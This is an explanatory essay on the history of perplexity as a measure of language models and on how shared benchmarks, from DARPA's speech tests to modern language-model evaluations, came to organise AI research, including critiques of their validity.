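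Vocabulary size alone doesn't measure the difficulty of a speech task, because a grammar can rule out nearly all of a large vocabulary at any given point. ARPA's participants used the "branching factor", the average number of words that the grammar allows next. Jelinek was still calling this a "false measure" in 2009. For example, if every sentence in a language starts with the same ten words and ends with any one of 1,000 names, the branching factor is (10 × 1 + 1,000) / 11, or about 92. But each sentence contains only one real choice, and the perplexity, calculated by the method below, is 1.9.

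In 1977 Jelinek, Robert Mercer, Lalit Bahl and Jim Baker presented a short abstract on measuring the difficulty of speech tasks to the Acoustical Society of America. They used counterexamples to show that vocabulary size and two versions of the branching factor were inadequate measures, and proposed perplexity instead. Their table compared three tasks, the last from Carnegie Mellon.

| Task | Vocabulary | Dynamic branching factor | Perplexity per word | Perplexity per phone |
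|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM-Lasers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 21.11 | 2.14 |
| IBM-Raleigh | 250 | 7.32 | 7.74 | 1.69 |
| CMU-AIX05 | 1,011 | 35 | 6.41 | 1.52 |

The first and last tasks have vocabularies of almost the same size, but the perplexity of one is more than three times that of the other. The Carnegie Mellon language had fewer effective choices per word than random digits, which have a perplexity of 10. The Carnegie Mellon task looks nearly five times as hard as IBM-Raleigh when measured by branching factor, but slightly easier when measured by perplexity.

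The new measure was convenient for IBM, since both of IBM's tasks came out harder than the Carnegie Mellon one. (In 2009 Jelinek remembered a wider gap, with a perplexity of about 7 for IBM's grammar and 2 for ARPA's.) Even so, the example of the 1,000 names shows that the complaint about branching factors was fair. According to the abstract, perplexity also had "certain weaknesses". One, which Jelinek later spelled out, is that it ignores how alike words sound. Another is that the size of the difference between tasks depends on the unit. In the table, IBM-Lasers looks 3.3 times as hard as CMU-AIX05 per word but only 1.4 times as hard per phone.

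### Entropy, cross-entropy and perplexity

All three quantities start from surprise. A word with probability p has a surprise of log2(1/p) bits, so a word with probability 1/2 has one bit of surprise and a word with probability 1/8 has three.

Entropy is the average surprise for somebody who knows the true probabilities P:

H(P) = − Σ P(w) log2 P(w)

Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the entropy in bits. Ten equally likely digits have an entropy of 3.32 bits and a perplexity of 10. If a speaker answers "yes" nine times out of ten and "no" otherwise, the entropy is 0.47 bits and the perplexity is 1.4, even though the vocabulary has two words.

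Cross-entropy is the average surprise for somebody who relies on a model M that may be wrong:

H(P, M) = − Σ P(w) log2 M(w)

A model's cross-entropy can never be lower than the entropy, and the difference measures how inaccurate the model is. A model that assigns equal probability to "yes" and "no" for the same speaker has a cross-entropy of one bit and a perplexity of 2. A model that reverses the speaker's two probabilities has a cross-entropy of about 3 bits and a perplexity of about 8, which is four times the number of words in the language.

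Nobody knows the true probabilities of English, but researchers can estimate a model's cross-entropy by averaging its surprise over a long text. Suppose the text has just four words, and the model gave the words that actually came next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The surprises are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, for a total of 9 bits, or 2.25 bits per word. The perplexity is 2^2.25, or about 4.76. The model did as well on this text as if it had given equal probability to about 4.76 words each time.

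If the model gives any word in the text a probability of zero, the perplexity is infinite, however well it predicted the rest. This is a serious problem for programs that learn by counting. Rosenfeld (1994), in *Adaptive Statistical Language Modeling*, counted three-word sequences in 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*, using a 20,000-word vocabulary, and found that 32% of the three-word sequences in new text from the same source had not occurred before. Language modellers therefore spent much of their effort on "smoothing", setting aside some probability for sequences that did not occur in the training text.

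### From measuring the task to measuring the model

In 1977 perplexity measured the difficulty of the task. IBM's researchers had written the grammar themselves, so the program could use its exact probabilities, and cross-entropy and entropy were equal. Around 1978 the group moved from artificial grammars to sentences from IBM's internal correspondence, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Stan Petrick, a linguist in the group, had promised to "just make a little grammar" for real English but never did. The group settled for trigrams, which estimate the probability of each word from the two words before it.

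From then on, the group's perplexity figures depended on both the text and the model. They could be used to compare how hard different texts were for one model to predict, or how well different models predicted the same text. The second use seems to have gradually become the main one, while the first continued. *Towards an Improved Performance Measure for Language Models* (Ueberla, 1997) listed both as current practice, and *Two Decades of Statistical Language Modeling* (Rosenfeld, 2000) still gave both interpretations of the number.

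Perplexity was originally used to measure the difficulty of a speech task, and it did this fairly well as long as everything else stayed the same. Language Log's *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise* describes an experiment by Chin-Hui Lee and I-Fan Chen, who ran one recogniser on one set of recordings with four language models. Word error rate is the number of words that a program gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken.

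| Language model | Perplexity | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trigram | 58 | 5.1% |
| Bigram (one preceding word) | 110 | 7.4% |
| Word frequencies only | 742 | 32.8% |
| None | 4,987 | 69.2% |

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Language Modelling* gives a similar result from 1988. The error rate on a 997-word task fell from 29.4% with no language model to 6.3% at a perplexity of about 60, and to 4.2% at a perplexity of about 20.

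Perplexity tracks error rates much less closely across different tasks. In a table in ISIP's *Performance vs. Perplexity*, an air travel task with a perplexity of 12 and a naval task with a perplexity of 60 both have error rates of 4%. Conversational speech has about half the perplexity of read newspaper text but twice the error rate, presumably because people mumble. Perplexity also doesn't predict what people find hard. Language Log cites a 1978 study in which listeners misheard or rejected only 2.3% of isolated words from a vocabulary of over 26,000. Extending the trend in Lee and Chen's results to that vocabulary would give a machine an error rate of about 90%, although the post warns that the projection is unreliable.

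### A standard text for English

In *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English* (1992), Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues at IBM proposed that the whole field measure its progress on one text, the Brown Corpus, which contains about a million words from 500 documents printed in 1961. They trained a trigram model on 583 million words, including news agency reports, Canadian parliamentary proceedings, Sherlock Holmes stories and IBM office mail. Its cross-entropy on the Brown Corpus was 1.75 bits per character. Cross-entropy cannot be lower than entropy, so this was also an upper bound on the entropy of printed English. The standard Unix compression program needed 4.43 bits per character for the same text.

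Earlier estimates of the entropy of English, beginning with one by Claude Shannon in 1951, had relied on people guessing the next letter in samples of a few hundred letters at most. Those estimates were lower than 1.75 bits, and Brown and colleagues thought that people probably predicted English better than their program. They considered their figure more reliable because the sample was much larger. Anyone with a model could also repeat the calculation on a modest budget.

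They called the paper a gauntlet and hoped to "unleash a fury of competitive energy". They insisted that nobody use any knowledge of the test text in building a model, because a competitor could cheat that way, perhaps without meaning to. Even a list of the characters that appeared in the test text would noticeably lower a model's cross-entropy, and a list of the words would lower it further. They scored by the character so that competitors would not have to agree on a vocabulary.

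They wrote that, from a linguist's point of view, the trigram "seems almost moronic", because it ignores grammar and meaning beyond a few neighbouring words. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *signal symbol measure model* describes how the IBM group turned speech recognition from a study of language and perception into a problem of statistical data processing. Green (2026), reviewing Xiaochang Li's *Divination Engines*, reports that Li traces a lasting "data orthodoxy" to the same history. Perplexity suited this approach because one can calculate it without any theory of language. But it did not require the approach, since a grammarian's program would have scored better if it gave better probabilities. IBM's researchers were "sure" that grammar would beat trigrams, and in 1987 they commissioned a treebank, a collection of sentences with their grammatical structure marked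 by hand, to help prove it.

### When lower perplexity did not mean fewer errors

Brown and colleagues wrote that in speech recognition, translation and spelling correction, models with lower cross-entropy "lead directly to better performance". During the 1990s speech researchers found that this was often untrue. Rosenfeld's 1994 model had 32% to 39% lower perplexity than a standard trigram but reduced the errors of Carnegie Mellon's recogniser by only 10% to 14%. Other researchers reported models with lower perplexity that made recognition worse.

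Ueberla explained the problem with a vocabulary of four words. One model gives "are", "bar", "cookie" and "dinner" probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Suppose somebody says "bar", and the sound fits "bar" and "are" about equally well. The recogniser multiplies each word's probability from the sound by its probability from the language model and picks the word with the highest result. With the first model it picks "are". With the second it picks "bar", even though that model gave "bar" a lower probability and so has a higher perplexity on this word. Perplexity depends only on the probability of the right word, but recognition also depends on the probabilities of the words it could be confused with.

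Clarkson and Robinson, in *Towards Improved Language Model Evaluation Measures* (1999), tested this on a larger scale. They built a standard trigram model and a mixture of several smaller models for different topics and styles, and adjusted the training data until both had a perplexity of 134.4. On broadcast news, the recogniser got 37.9% of words wrong with the trigram and 39.3% with the mixture. Both models had given the correct words almost the same spread of probabilities, so the difference in errors had to come from the probabilities they gave the wrong words.

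They then built 50 models of several kinds, trained on different amounts of two collections of text, and tested them all in the recogniser. Perplexity and word error rate had a correlation of 0.955, which seems to conflict with the claim that perplexity was a poor guide. The correlation was probably so high because the models varied so much. Almost any sensible score will rank a well-trained trigram model above a bigram model with little training data. Researchers usually have to choose between two good models that differ slightly, and the pair with equal perplexities shows how perplexity can fail in such cases.

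In 1998 Stanley Chen, Douglas Beeferman and Ronald Rosenfeld had reached a similar result with more than thirty models. Perplexity predicted word error rate remarkably well among simple word-sequence models trained on text like the test, but less well when they included other kinds of model. Chelba (2017), in *Language Modeling in the Era of Abundant Data*, found the two "really well correlated" as he increased the size of models with the same vocabulary and training set from millions of stored word sequences to billions. So perplexity was a good guide to whether a bigger version of the same model would work better, but it was less reliable for judging new ideas.

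### Why researchers kept it

Ueberla wrote in 1997 that researchers had known about these problems for some time but still used perplexity because no better measure was widely accepted. As an alternative, researchers at IBM had suggested counting the words to which a model gave a very low probability, since these "surprises" often coincided with recognition errors. When Clarkson and Robinson tested this count on their 50 models, it predicted error rates less well than perplexity did. Another proposal, "acoustic perplexity", took account of words that sound alike, but a study found it proportional to ordinary perplexity.

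Clarkson and Robinson's best measure combined the probability of the right word with the entropy of the model's whole prediction. It raised the correlation with error rate to 0.971. When they used it to tune their mixture models, error rates fell by 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant, but a laboratory that switched to the new measure would have been unable to compare its results with years of published work. The French group that proposed a wider count of unemployment faced a similar difficulty.

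Perplexity was also easier to measure than the error rate. Measuring an error rate required a working recogniser and a lot of recorded speech, and the result depended on how all the recogniser's parts interacted. Perplexity could be calculated from just the model and a text. Lowering a model's perplexity on a text is mathematically the same as raising the probability it gives to that text, which programmers were already training their models to do. From the start, then, they were training models to improve the measure used to judge them. They could adjust a model automatically to improve its perplexity, but Rosenfeld wrote in 1994 that this was usually impossible for the error rate.

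There is also a good argument for perplexity besides convenience. *perplexity versus error rate* (2014), a blog post, gives the example of a sentence that begins "Mary likes her coffee with milk and". A good model might predict "sugar" and a bad one "socks", but no single answer is right, so it makes little sense to count every prediction but one as an error. It is fairer to measure how much probability the model gave to the word that came next. The argument applies to any program that predicts text, including the many unrelated to speech.

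By 2000, according to Rosenfeld's survey, the field had a rule of thumb for reductions in perplexity. A reduction of 5% usually made no practical difference, one of 10% to 20% was noteworthy and usually improved the application somewhat, and one of 30% or more was significant and rare. Rosenfeld still recommended judging a model by how well it performed in the application it was built for, and the government-run speech evaluations scored recognisers by their errors.

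### The Penn Treebank and its 10,000 words

Language modellers did come to share a standard text. The most popular was the *Wall Street Journal* part of the Penn Treebank, another collection with hand-marked grammar, rather than the Brown Corpus. Mikolov, Deoras and colleagues (2011), in *Empirical Evaluation and Combination of Advanced Language Modeling Techniques*, note that many researchers used it with the same settings, which was rare in the field. These researchers trained on the same 930,000 words, tested on the same 82,000, and used the same 10,000-word vocabulary, replacing any word outside it with a marker for "unknown".

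A simple trigram model had a perplexity of 165.2 on this test. The best model of word sequences, a five-word model with Kneser-Ney smoothing, had 141.2. A recurrent neural network, which reads a text word by word and keeps a running summary of it, reached 124.7. Mikolov and colleagues reached 79.4 by combining many models. That is less than half the trigram model's perplexity, but measured in bits per word, it fell from 7.4 to 6.3. They warned that percentages could mislead, because a 20% cut in perplexity is a 4.8% cut in entropy for a model that starts at 100 and only 3.6% for one that starts at 500.

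They also tested their neural networks in a speech recogniser, on a larger newspaper task. Adding the network lowered the perplexity by 37%, from 212 to 133, and the word error rate by 16%, from 12.2% to 10.2%. Rosenfeld had obtained similar results in 1994 with another method. Both times, the error rate fell along with perplexity, but by a smaller percentage.

Shared settings made the numbers comparable. The Kneser-Ney five-word method had a perplexity of 141.2 on the Penn Treebank, 212 on that newspaper task, and 67.6 on a later benchmark with about a billion words of training text, according to Chelba. The method was essentially the same each time, and the perplexities differed because of the text, the vocabulary and the amount of training data.

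Vocabulary is the least obvious of these. Rosenfeld pointed out in 1994 that a model with a smaller vocabulary "paradoxically" tends to have a lower perplexity, because it leaves out the rare words that are hardest to predict. A model with no vocabulary would treat every word as "unknown", predict "unknown" with certainty and achieve a perfect perplexity of 1. The 10,000-word vocabulary limit on the Penn Treebank was acceptable because everyone used the same limit.

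### Converting to bits per byte

Modern language models do not share a common vocabulary. Each has a tokenizer, a program that cuts text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Developers usually report a model's loss, which is its average surprise per token measured in natural logarithms. The exponential of the loss is the perplexity. A model that cuts text into longer tokens has to predict more text with each one, so its perplexity per token tends to be higher even if it predicts the text equally well.

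The usual remedy is to divide the total surprise by the length of the text in bytes, a byte being the unit in which computers store characters. A plain English letter takes one byte. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion:

bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × (loss / ln 2)

Suppose two models read the same text of 1,000 bytes.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text | 250 | 200 |
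| Perplexity per token | 12 | 16 |
| Loss per token | 2.48 | 2.77 |
| Bits per token | 3.58 | 4.00 |
| Bits for the whole text | 896 | 800 |
| Bits per byte | 0.90 | 0.80 |

Model B predicts this text better, even though model A has the lower perplexity. The same result can look very different in different units. Brown and colleagues' 1.75 bits per character equals a perplexity of 3.4 per character, or about 1,250 per word.

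The distortion can be worse when comparing languages. *Apples to Apples* (2026) describes a model given text in a script it was not trained on. Its tokenizer breaks the text into very small pieces, down to single bytes. Dividing the total surprise by so many pieces lowers the perplexity, even though the model has not learned the language.

Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, argue that bits per byte still depends on the tokeniser, although many researchers think it solves the problem of comparing models with different tokenisers. *Objective vs. Search* (2026) calls bits per byte "directly comparable across tokenisers", and *zip2zip* (2025) calls the corresponding byte-level perplexity "vocabulary-agnostic". Schaeffer and Koyejo collected eight such statements. To show the problem, they considered untrained models that give every token the same probability.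 A larger vocabulary means more bits per token but fewer tokens per byte, and the two effects do not cancel. On English web text, the model with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens had the best score, although none of the models had learned anything.

One can defend bits per byte against this objection. The usual tokenizers turn common strings of letters into single tokens, so one built from English text already contains some information about English, and it is reasonable for the score to reflect that. Schaeffer and Koyejo accept that bits per byte correctly measures how compactly a model and its tokenizer together can encode a text, but they object to reading it as a measure of what the model has learned or how useful it is.

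Their evidence on usefulness comes from 85 versions of one network, trained on the same documents with different tokenizers. They compared each version's bits per byte on the text of four benchmarks with its score on them. The correlation was +0.02 for a test of grammar, −0.22 and −0.28 for two programming tests, and −0.30 for mathematical word problems, where a negative number means that better prediction went with better scores. The strongest correlation accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in scores. The models were close in ability and the scores were noisy, which would weaken any correlation, but the least noisy test also had the weakest correlation.

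Their explanation is close to Ueberla's. In a multiple-choice test, the surprise at the correct answer depends on how likely the model is to produce any of the listed options and how likely it is to choose the right one among them. Accuracy depends only on the choice. In 49 trained models, changing the tokenizer mostly altered the probability of producing a listed option, so bits per byte changed, but there was no reason for accuracy to change.

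The paper also shows that testing models of widely different sizes can make a measure look better than it is. An earlier study had defended another score, which compares a model with the plain frequencies of its tokens, by reporting a correlation of 0.989 with bits per character. The study's models ranged from 33 million to 1.13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and larger models do better on both scores. When Schaeffer and Koyejo removed the effect of size, the correlation fell to 0.057.

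These results bear on a claim machine learning researchers have often made, that predicting text well, or equivalently compressing it, is a form of intelligence, so a language model's loss measures how intelligent it is. Schaeffer and Koyejo conjecture that this holds only for models that already predict text almost as well as possible, and that for other models, intelligence lies in telling a right answer from plausible wrong ones. They offer no proof, and most of the models they trained had between 1 billion and 1.6 billion parameters, small by 2026 standards. Their evidence also concerns changes of tokenizer, so it does not contradict Chelba's finding that when the vocabulary and training data stay the same, a larger model with lower perplexity usually does its job better.

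## How shared scoring became a condition of research funding

In 1987 DARPA, the US defence research agency, began testing the speech laboratories it funded. The laboratories had to run their programs on recordings from a common collection. A government standards office chose the recordings and wrote the rules for counting errors. This approach, called the common task method, organises research around a shared task, shared data and scoring by a neutral party. Researchers usually call it benchmarking, though those who dislike it call it a "bake-off". It began as a way to win back a funder's trust, and within about twenty years most AI research used it.

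### Why the funders wanted a score

The agency had once asked for little proof. J. C. R. Licklider, who directed its early computing programmes, preferred to fund people rather than projects, and in 1963 MIT received $2.2 million with few conditions. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), which reconstructs this history from archives and 45 interviews, reports that programme managers in the 1980s still lacked the technical knowledge to judge the work. Grantees avoided embarrassing one another at meetings, so managers had to go by "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness".

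Speech recognition and machine translation had particularly bad reputations. John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, had written a pessimistic report on machine translation in 1966 and a much ruder letter about speech recognition in 1969. In the letter, he compared speech recognition's appeal to funders with that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and added, "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamor." DARPA's speech project of the 1970s did little to change this reputation. Jelinek recalls that it was declared a success because it "met its goals". DARPA then funded hardly any speech research for ten years.

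*A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) describes how researchers came to declare problems solved. They promised more in each proposal than in the last, and when the grant ran out they reported that they had solved every problem. In the late 1980s Kenneth Church was working on a program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. Colleagues told him that this problem and all of syntax had been solved, and that he should try something harder. He was nervous about presenting the work in 1988, but the audience was glad to see a program that did what its author said it did.

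In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget for speech research, proposed a way to show immediately what the money was buying. According to Koch and Peterson, laboratories would compete for the highest accuracy on data they had not seen, the winner would get the grant, and everyone would have to share their methods. Charles Wayne, newly arrived from the National Security Agency, organised the first competition in 1987, and other accounts credit him with the whole idea. In *Emerging trends*, a tribute to Wayne, Church (2017) calls the idea "glamour-and-deceit-proof" and argues that nobody could have funded any other sort of programme in America at the time.

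*AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) and *State-of-the-Art* (Campolo, 2025) both draw on Porter's explanation of why institutions turn to numbers, and it fits this case well. Speech researchers were under suspicion, and a score let a manager defend the budget without understanding the methods. Some agencies still objected that no amount of measuring would turn water into gasoline, and one researcher said the tests were "like being in first grade again".

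Researchers shared a test before any funder required them to. Orr and Kang describe how, in the early 1960s, two Bell Labs researchers, Highleyman and Kamentsky, had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits, and put the resulting 1,800 characters on punch cards. A recognition method whose inventors had reported 78.4% accuracy was only 19.6% accurate on these characters. One of the inventors, Bledsoe, later trained his program on characters from 40 of the writers and tested it on those from the other ten, which was probably the first recorded use of separate training and test data. Highleyman offered to mail copies of the collection to anyone who paid for reproduction and shipping. He called it an "unintended, incomplete, yet interesting, available and temporary standard" and thought a proper one would need far more care, but other laboratories adopted it.

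### One evaluation, step by step

*Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* (Pallett, 1988) sets out the rules for the DARPA speech test of June 1988. David Pallett worked at the National Bureau of Standards, which became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) later that year.

The task, known as Resource Management, was to recognise spoken questions and commands about navy ships, such as "How many ships were in Galveston May 3rd?" The contractor BBN had composed 2,800 sentences containing 991 different words, and Texas Instruments had recorded people reading them. Each laboratory had to run its program both without a grammar, so that any word could follow any other, and with a grammar that listed the permitted pairs of words, which reduced the perplexity to about 60.

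At a workshop in May, researchers recognised that eight of the twelve test speakers also appeared in recordings that laboratories might use for training. Training on those recordings would have helped any program that was supposed to understand unfamiliar speakers, so the researchers made a late correction and agreed on a standard training set of 72 other speakers.

For the test, Pallett's office picked 300 sentences that no earlier test had used, 25 from each of the twelve speakers. It held back a separate collection for later years. The test stayed hidden until the office sent the laboratories the recordings and scoring software. The laboratories ran their own programs and calculated their own scores, but they also had to give the office their raw output to analyse.

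The output had to follow a standard spelling. In the previous year's tests, Carnegie Mellon's program had printed "CITRUS-1" for one pronunciation of "citrus", and BBN's had treated San Diego as two words, although the official list counted it as one.

The scoring software lined up each printed sentence with the correct one and calculated the word error rate. Suppose the speaker says "show the ships in port" and the speech recognizer prints "show ships in the fort". The recognizer has left out "the" before "ships", inserted "the" after "in", and mistaken "port" for "fort". That makes three errors for five spoken words, or a word error rate of 60%.

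Several of the scoring rules could have gone the other way. Printing "max" for "maximum" counted as an error, although the meaning was the same, and so did leaving out "the", which the best programs often did. Confusing words that sound alike, such as "two" and "to", now counted as correct when the program used no grammar, because it had only the sound to go by. This was a change from 1987, and Pallett expected it to improve scores slightly. Melvyn Hunt, a researcher in Ottawa, had shown that the method of lining up a program's output with the correct sentence made bad programs look better than they were. He simulated a program that got four words in five wrong and left out 26.9% of the words, but the scoring method counted only 0.16% as left out. The bias almost disappeared for good programs.

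The laboratories prepared these results for a meeting in June, where their competitors and DARPA's managers would see them. Under Sears's plan, the laboratory with the best score would win the grant. In practice, the link between scores and funding seems to have been looser, since DARPA brought in more teams in the second year, and Orr and Kang report that some laboratories took part without DARPA funding. But a laboratory that wanted its grant renewed now had to show progress on a score it had not chosen.

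Koch and Peterson say that these contests settled an old argument between statistical and rule-based approaches. In 1987 BBN's statistical program narrowly beat a rule-based one from Carnegie Mellon, and in 1988, with five more teams competing, the statistical approach won decisively. Pallett's notes make the 1987 result look less solid. BBN reported its first scores in March, and Carnegie Mellon followed about a month later with scores on a different set of recorded sentences. BBN's program had also been trained on its speakers' voices, while Carnegie Mellon's had to recognize ten speakers it had not heard before. The June 1988 test used the same sentences for both types of program so that people could compare them. By then Carnegie Mellon was also reporting results from SPHINX, a statistical program of its own.

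When a task became too easy, DARPA replaced it. *CSR Corpus Development* introduces the successor to the "now old" Resource Management recordings, which had been in use for five years. The new corpus has an unlimited vocabulary and includes spontaneous speech. Somebody also had to collect and distribute the data for shared tests. Jelinek recalls asking Wayne's superior at DARPA in 1987 for a large American collection of text, a request that led to the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania. In 1992 DARPA and NIST extended shared testing to document search through an annual conference built around common tasks.

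### Fast agreement on a single value

In most sciences, researchers weigh a claim for its accuracy, simplicity, explanatory power and cost, and it may take years before most of them accept or forget it. Koch and Peterson call this organic evaluation. It had worked badly in early AI, whose leading figures did not agree on what intelligence was. John McCarthy wanted to build it from formal logic, while Marvin Minsky expected it to emerge from many limited parts working together, and no experiment of the time could decide between them. Benchmarking replaced this debate with formal evaluation, in which everyone agrees in advance to judge programs by one value, here the accuracy of their predictions, and the program with the best score wins.

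Church and Hestness lived through the change and mostly approve of it. They remember the earlier disputes as "content-free", with reviewers giving high marks to papers from their own school of thought. Few papers on language processing had an evaluation section in the early 1990s, but almost all did ten years later. They complain, however, that reviewers now look at the numbers and hardly ask what anyone has learned from them.

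The researchers who had resented DARPA's tests soon began running the tests themselves, in some laboratories every hour. A researcher with a new idea could find out within hours whether it had helped. Being measured changed how these researchers worked, as it had for the law school deans, but the researchers found the experience more pleasant. Mark Liberman, a linguist who had worked at Bell Labs, compared it to gambling and called the cycle of training and testing "addictive".

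Campolo suggests that benchmarks reduce conflict in a field that would otherwise fight over theory. Two researchers who disagree about the nature of language can still agree on whose system made fewer errors, so they compete on that instead of arguing about theory. He also suggests that steadily improving scores encourage people to expect a similar gain next year. When scores approach the maximum, researchers design a harder test and scores start rising again, so the expectation persists. Campolo does not test either hypothesis, but Coles's straight line through the chess ratings is a good example of the second.

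Koch and Peterson argue that agreement on one value eventually produced a "monoculture" in which nearly everybody builds larger and larger neural networks. As part of their evidence, they searched 90,000 papers from 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018 for keywords belonging to five approaches to AI. The number of papers on neural networks rose sharply in 2013, while the numbers for the other approaches stayed roughly flat and so made up a shrinking share of a fast-growing field.

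The count shows that the field narrowed, but it is harder to show that benchmarking was the cause. By Koch and Peterson's own account, many methods flourished during the first 25 years of benchmarking. They explain this partly by limits on data and computing power, which kept the methods close in accuracy, and partly by the fact that researchers still gave some weight to other standards. Early machine learning papers, for example, often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which favored programs that learned from little data. Tables of accuracy alone later replaced most of these plots. And neural networks pulled ahead because they made better use of graphics processors and very large datasets than their rivals could.

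A revised version of the study, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, deals with this better by describing a symbiosis. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, and large neural networks were very accurate. The networks were also so opaque that reviewers had trouble judging them by anything else, which made benchmarks even more important. On this account, benchmarking led to a monoculture only after a method appeared that was both very accurate and very hard to understand. In the 2024 version, Koch and Peterson say it is impossible to know whether the field would have done better with more variety, and they grant that the monoculture has brought AI closer to its founders' goal of general intelligence than free exploration did.

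### Machine learning as a sport

Orr and Kang compare a benchmark dataset to a professional basketball court. Every court has the same lines, so a win in Toronto is comparable to a win in New Orleans. They trace three stages in benchmarking's development into a competitive sport. Highleyman's punch cards created a community of participants, DARPA and NIST supplied official rules, and the Netflix Prize attracted large numbers of people.

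In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered $1 million to anyone who could improve the accuracy of its film recommendations by 10%. It released 100 million ratings that 480,189 customers had given to 17,770 films, and set aside three million more for scoring. Over 50,000 people from 186 countries took part. A public leaderboard showed how close each team was to the target.

The winning team passed 10% in June 2009 with a combination of 104 algorithms. Netflix never used it, because its engineers judged that the extra accuracy did not justify the work of deploying it. The company had also started streaming films in 2007 and could now see what people watched, when they paused and whether they finished. It therefore cared much less about predicting star ratings, the problem on which the contest had accurately measured progress. DARPA's sponsors saw a milder mismatch between what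 evaluations measured and what they needed. Church and Hestness cite Jack Godfrey, who saw a large gap between how well systems did in academic bake-offs and how well they did the jobs that government and industry wanted done.

### A few datasets from a few institutions

If scores on shared data decide what counts as progress, it matters who makes the data. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton, Hanna and Foster, 2021) examined which datasets machine learning papers used and where the datasets came from. It found that researchers working on a given task concentrated on fewer datasets over time. Twelve institutions had introduced the datasets that accounted for more than half of all recorded uses. Looking back on the same work, Koch and Peterson say that companies and elite universities produce most of the benchmarks the field uses.

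Many datasets also serve purposes their makers never planned. Orr and Kang report that a study found over 70% of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer vision papers came from other domains. They also give an example from language research, where a dataset designed to test shopping recommendations became a common test of whether a program can tell if a review is favourable.

Researchers share datasets partly for legitimate reasons. Good datasets are expensive, and scores are comparable only if people use the same one, which was the great merit of the Penn Treebank. But a convention can become entrenched without anybody defending it, because even a newcomer who thinks the standard dataset is poor has to report results on it so that reviewers can compare them with earlier work.

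### Whether a benchmark measures what its name says

Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A spelling test may give each child the same mark two days in a row and still be a bad test of intelligence. Word error rate had few problems of this kind because it was supposed to measure transcription errors and, apart from the quirks that Hunt found, it did. Later benchmarks had more ambitious names. GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) averages a system's scores on nine language tasks, giving each task equal weight. Campolo calls this weighting somewhat arbitrary.

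Raji and colleagues (2021) attacked this ambition in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The title refers to a children's book in which Grover, the *Sesame Street* character, visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world. After several rooms of assorted objects, he reaches a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside. They argue that a benchmark presented as a test of general ability also contains only a finite set of examples, which particular people selected for particular reasons, and that a high score is evidence about performance on similar tasks. They would keep benchmarks for well-defined tasks and stop presenting them as milestones on the way to general intelligence.

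A driving test covers only a few miles of road, but it can be a fair sample of driving because the examiner knows roughly what driving consists of and can choose a route that includes the main parts. Nobody has a comparable list for general intelligence, so nobody can say whether nine language tasks, or nine hundred, are a fair sample of it. A broad collection of tests can still show that one system does better than another on most of the things people have thought to test. That is useful to know, but it is a more modest claim than one would infer from the tests' names.

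Recent reviews indicate that benchmark makers have changed little in response to the criticism. For *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts examined 445 language model benchmarks. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, so in most cases a reader could not tell whether a small lead was due to chance. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) finds that the makers of many of the most prominent benchmarks play down construct validity and present their results as signs of progress toward artificial general intelligence. They claim to measure knowledge or reasoning broadly but mostly test science and engineering subjects, above all mathematics. The paper concludes that these benchmarks serve more as flexible marketing material than as measuring instruments. This judgement about motives is harder to establish than the narrowness of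 the questions.

### Broken rules and real progress

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accepts most of the case against benchmarks. In his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he lists the charges, including bias, badly paid annotators and the advantage to large companies, and then writes, "All of this is true." He is interested in the fact that benchmarks drove progress anyway, even though researchers broke the statistical rule that was supposed to make benchmarks trustworthy.

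The rule is that test data should stay locked away until the end. Suppose someone fixes k models before seeing any results and tests them all on n questions. With 95% confidence, every measured accuracy will then lie within this distance of the model's true accuracy on questions of the same kind:

√( ln(40k) / 2n )

With 10,000 questions, the margin of error is 1.4 percentage points for one model and only 2.3 points for a thousand models. So the same test set can be used to score many models, provided nobody uses the results to design the next model.

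Researchers do that, and the guarantee then fails. On a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions, for example, a contestant could submit 1,000 sets of answers chosen by tossing a coin. Each set would score close to 50%. The contestant could then reverse every answer in the sets that scored below half, and answer each question by a majority vote of the 1,000 sets. The result would score about 60% on this test, because the contestant has learned a little about its answer key, but 50% on any other.

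By this reasoning, years of work on the same few test sets should have produced much false progress. Hardt answers by distinguishing scores from rankings. When researchers built a new test set for ImageNet, accuracies fell but the better models mostly stayed ahead. In the DARPA tests, rankings alone had been enough to show that statistical methods beat hand-written rules. Most contestants were also trying to build something that worked, and the coin-tossing strategy does not help with that.

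Hardt defends benchmarks as a way of finding better methods, while Raji and colleagues attack them as a measure of general ability, so they disagree less than it first appears. A benchmark can identify the better of two methods even if its name exaggerates what it tests. The history supports Hardt on methods, since the neural networks that won on benchmarks went on to work in products used by many millions of people. It doesn't show that a system scoring 90% on a test of "understanding" is nine-tenths of the way to understanding.

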